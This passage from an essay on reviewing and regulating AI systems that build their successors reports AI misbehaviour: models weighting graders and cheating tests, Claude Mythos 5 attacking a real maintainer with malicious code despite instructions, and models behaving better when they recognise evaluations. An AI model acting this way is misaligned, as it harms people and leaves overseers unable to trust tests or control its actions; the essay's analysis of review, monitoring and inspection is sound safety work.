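The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. But they suggest that more training with graders can make a model give more weight to the grader, which is the risk in the agent's proposal. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on another model that had been trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model, so the method seems to detect a known tendency.

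The company should write down the grounds for refusal before it sees any results. These four seem reasonable.

| Question | Evidence | Refuse if |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use the approved code and data? | A comparison of the files | Nobody can explain a difference |
| What does the grader reward? | Its code and a sample of tasks | Nobody on the team can predict its score for an unfamiliar answer |
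| Is the improvement real? | New tasks graded by people who don't know which model did them | Most of the gain disappears |
| Does the successor side with the grader? | A test like that of Højmark and colleagues | The gap exceeds a limit set in advance |

Nobody can explain the old weights, so refusing only because nobody can explain the new ones would be a mistake. A refusal also needn't be final, since the agent could fix the grader and propose a smaller change.

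### No full specification

Some neural networks do have a complete specification. Zietsman describes ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Its designers have a table of the right advice for each situation, and engineers can prove that a network matches the table over the whole range of inputs. The proof's value still depends on the table's assumptions, which include perfect sensors and other aircraft that cooperate.

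Nobody could write such a table for a general-purpose AI system. Developers can specify some things the system must never do, such as changing the program that grades its successor, and then search the logs for violations. This covers only the dangers somebody thought of. For everything else, reviewers have to rely on judgement and on tests of examples, so their evidence will be weaker than what an avionics certifier would accept for critical software.

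### Reviewers who are less able than the system

The engineers at Darlington could follow every step of the code they inspected, given enough time. A reviewer of AI research may be given an argument that no person can follow, or one that seems clear but contains a mistake no person would notice.

A reviewer who is less able than the agent, and could never have designed an experiment, can often still check whether the agent ran it as described and whether the result appears again on a second attempt. When reviewers can't follow the work, they can reject it as unreviewable and ask for something simpler, as happened at Darlington. That may mean giving up a better method that is hard to explain, which a company with competitors will be reluctant to do. The more serious danger is a reviewer who wrongly believes they have understood the work. Testing the reviewer's predictions helps here too, because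 a reviewer who is mistaken in this way should get many of them wrong.

### Review tools that share the builder's flaws

People will need AI systems to help review AI-built AI, and those systems may have the same blind spots as the builder. Even AISI's investigation ran some of this risk, because it used Claude Opus 5 to run the simulated scenarios in which it tested Opus 5 itself and other Claude models. There is no sign that this distorted the results, but a bank would at least have to explain why it used a closely related model to help examine the one under review.

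Developers can measure reviewers' shared blind spots by planting faults. Suppose they hide 100 faults in a successor's training code, and a human reviewer misses 40 while an AI reviewer misses 20. If their mistakes were unrelated, about eight faults should get past both. If 18 do, the AI reviewer adds much less protection than you would expect from its score alone. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, but people tend to plant faults they can imagine.

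### Successors that arrive faster than reviews

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that the 2011 US bank guidance rested on the implicit assumption that a validated model stays stable until its next review. AI developers may be several versions ahead by then. If agents propose four important changes a week and reviewers can properly examine only three, 52 changes will be unexamined after a year. Reviewing them would take about 17 weeks, and later changes will already depend on some of them.

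Bodkin and colleagues criticise one description of the advanced stages of AI-assisted development, in which people steer hundreds or thousands of agents and look only at the exceptions. Nobody at those stages has to show that they understand what the agents produce.

A developer could agree in advance which changes are permitted. Zietsman cites the US Food and Drug Administration's change control plans, in which the maker of a medical AI system specifies which kinds of change it may make later and which results would require a new submission. Such plans suit routine retraining. A new training method would fall outside any sensible plan, and then the only dependable rule is that nobody builds on the change until reviewers have finished. The delay is a real drawback, as it was at Darlington.

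### Disasters with no loss record

Banks can compare their estimates with long records of defaults, but there is no record of catastrophes caused by AI-built AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists limited historical data among the unsolved difficulties of modelling such risks. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. If 20 generations of models passed without one, and each carried the same risk, we could be 95% confident only that the risk was below about 14% per generation. If each generation is more capable than the last, that figure understates how high the risk from the next one could be.

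Aviation suggests a partial answer, because its investigators study incidents as well as crashes. AISI's incident in July did no lasting harm that AISI knows of, but it led to months of work on why the model attacked. Regulators could require a similar investigation of every serious near miss. They would learn a good deal about how failures begin, though less about how often one would end in disaster.

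### Systems that react to being evaluated

A bank's default model gives the same estimates whether or not a validator is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently under test, because their software detected official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only then. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Engineers had written that software deliberately, whereas an AI model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

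After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. At first glance, the Claude models' results look like rapid progress.

| Model | Attempts to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
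| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |

Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. The share was far higher for the newer Claude models. These models may have become safer or better at noticing when they are being tested, and AISI could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

Awareness can also distort results in the other direction. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of them it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave better when it believes the consequences are real, or it might have called real results fake, as Mythos 5 called a real person fake.

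A bank validator who interviews a developer assumes some connection between what the developer says and does. That connection was poor for Mythos 5, so asking a model about its intentions isn't enough to establish what it will do. AISI replayed the incident with up to 16 added pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and unconnected to the exercise. When asked directly, the model increasingly said that an attack would harm a real person, but when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample. Even when AISI added an explicit instruction not to attack to the model's notes, it attacked in three samples out of 25.

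Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports test runs that none of the models tried could reliably distinguish from real use. Højmark and colleagues trained false beliefs into a model, partly because a capable model may treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one example, a model treated a grader's stated preference as a trap and followed OpenAI's leaders instead.

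Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. This is sensible, and it means failures should count for more than passes. A failure is a good reason to stop, but if the model may have recognised the test, a pass is a poor reason to go ahead and the developer needs other evidence, such as close monitoring of real use and limits that hold however the model behaves.

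### Where to set a comprehension threshold

If continuing depends on understanding, somebody has to decide how much understanding is enough. Bodkin and colleagues discuss earlier work which supposes that human oversight becomes meaningless below a critical level of understanding. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured the level.

Their proposal for a model's internals, to require as much understanding as the field has, avoids demanding the impossible. But if AI systems do most of the research and people everywhere understand less of it, the standard falls too. A fixed test, such as predicting 15 of 20 withheld results, would not fall in this way, though companies would learn to train people for it. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher who worried that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people had in mind. A pass mark is open to the same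 criticism, but JPMorgan's review shows that a condition can go unmet when nobody has to prove they have met it.

### Could understanding be a line between states?

In March 2024, scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed several limits on AI. One of these, in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would forbid any AI system to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", including by building new systems of similar or greater ability. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that many decision-makers already regard self-improvement as a red line, while researchers disagree about the risks.

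The Beijing wording requires human approval but not understanding. A company whose agents design a successor could comply by having an employee start the training run and sign a form. Requiring understanding would close that gap, because the employee would also have to explain what they had approved. Another Beijing limit would forbid systems that consistently cause their designers or regulators to misjudge whether the systems could breach the other limits. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test comes close to breaching this one.

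To enforce the limits, the statement proposes that countries open their markets only to other countries whose regulations pass an international audit. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* adds that developers should have to demonstrate safety to their own national authorities.

Aviation already works roughly like this. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. Since 2011, the United States and the European Union have also relied on much of each other's certification work. This saves manufacturers from proving everything twice, but each authority has to trust that the other has understood the aircraft.

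That belief weakened in 2019. China grounded the 737 MAX on March 11, the day after the second crash, and EASA followed on March 12. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, grounded it on March 13. EASA then reviewed Boeing's changes itself and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023. Mutual recognition survived, but other countries showed that they would stop relying on an American certificate when they doubted the work behind it.

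They could do so because the aircraft needed their airports and airspace. A country can't ground an AI model that runs in another country's data centre. Closing its market to the model would also achieve little if a company uses the model only for its own research and never sells it abroad. An agreement on AI-built AI would therefore need inspectors inside the country that builds it.

Inspectors could question the researchers without AI help, as Bodkin and colleagues propose. Knowledge is fairly hard to fake in a long conversation with an expert, whereas an AI system could write years of convincing design notes in a day. The worst problem is that a state could show inspectors a project its researchers understand well, so that they pass honestly, while it trains the real successor elsewhere.

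Inspectors looking for a hidden project would have to track the people or the computers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, treats the small number of people who can do this research, probably thousands or tens of thousands, as a partial safeguard. Automation weakens that safeguard, because a state could hide a project more easily if AI agents did most of the work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that automation is likely, but that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Large data centres are harder to hide than a few experts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore considers agreements that limit the size of training runs, with checks that both sides comply.

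How good would the checks have to be? Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that we lack clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes of AI systems that build better AI systems, and analyses the choice as a game between two parties. A simple version shows what inspection adds. Suppose each of two states gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and the other state then races too, cheating is worth

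4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d

This is less than 3 if d is above one third, so even poor inspection would be enough. But if racing alone is worth 10, inspectors have to catch more than 78% of cheats. The payoffs are invented, and a state that thinks a poorly understood successor might escape its control would value racing less. Still, the states that expect the most from AI-built AI would need the closest inspection.

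Examining researchers probably couldn't achieve that level of detection by itself, because inspectors can examine only the projects they know about. Finding hidden projects would have to depend mostly on limits on computing power. An understanding requirement could then apply to the large training runs that each state declares, with the other side's inspectors allowed to ask the questions. States would resist this, since a rival may learn from a good answer how to build the system.
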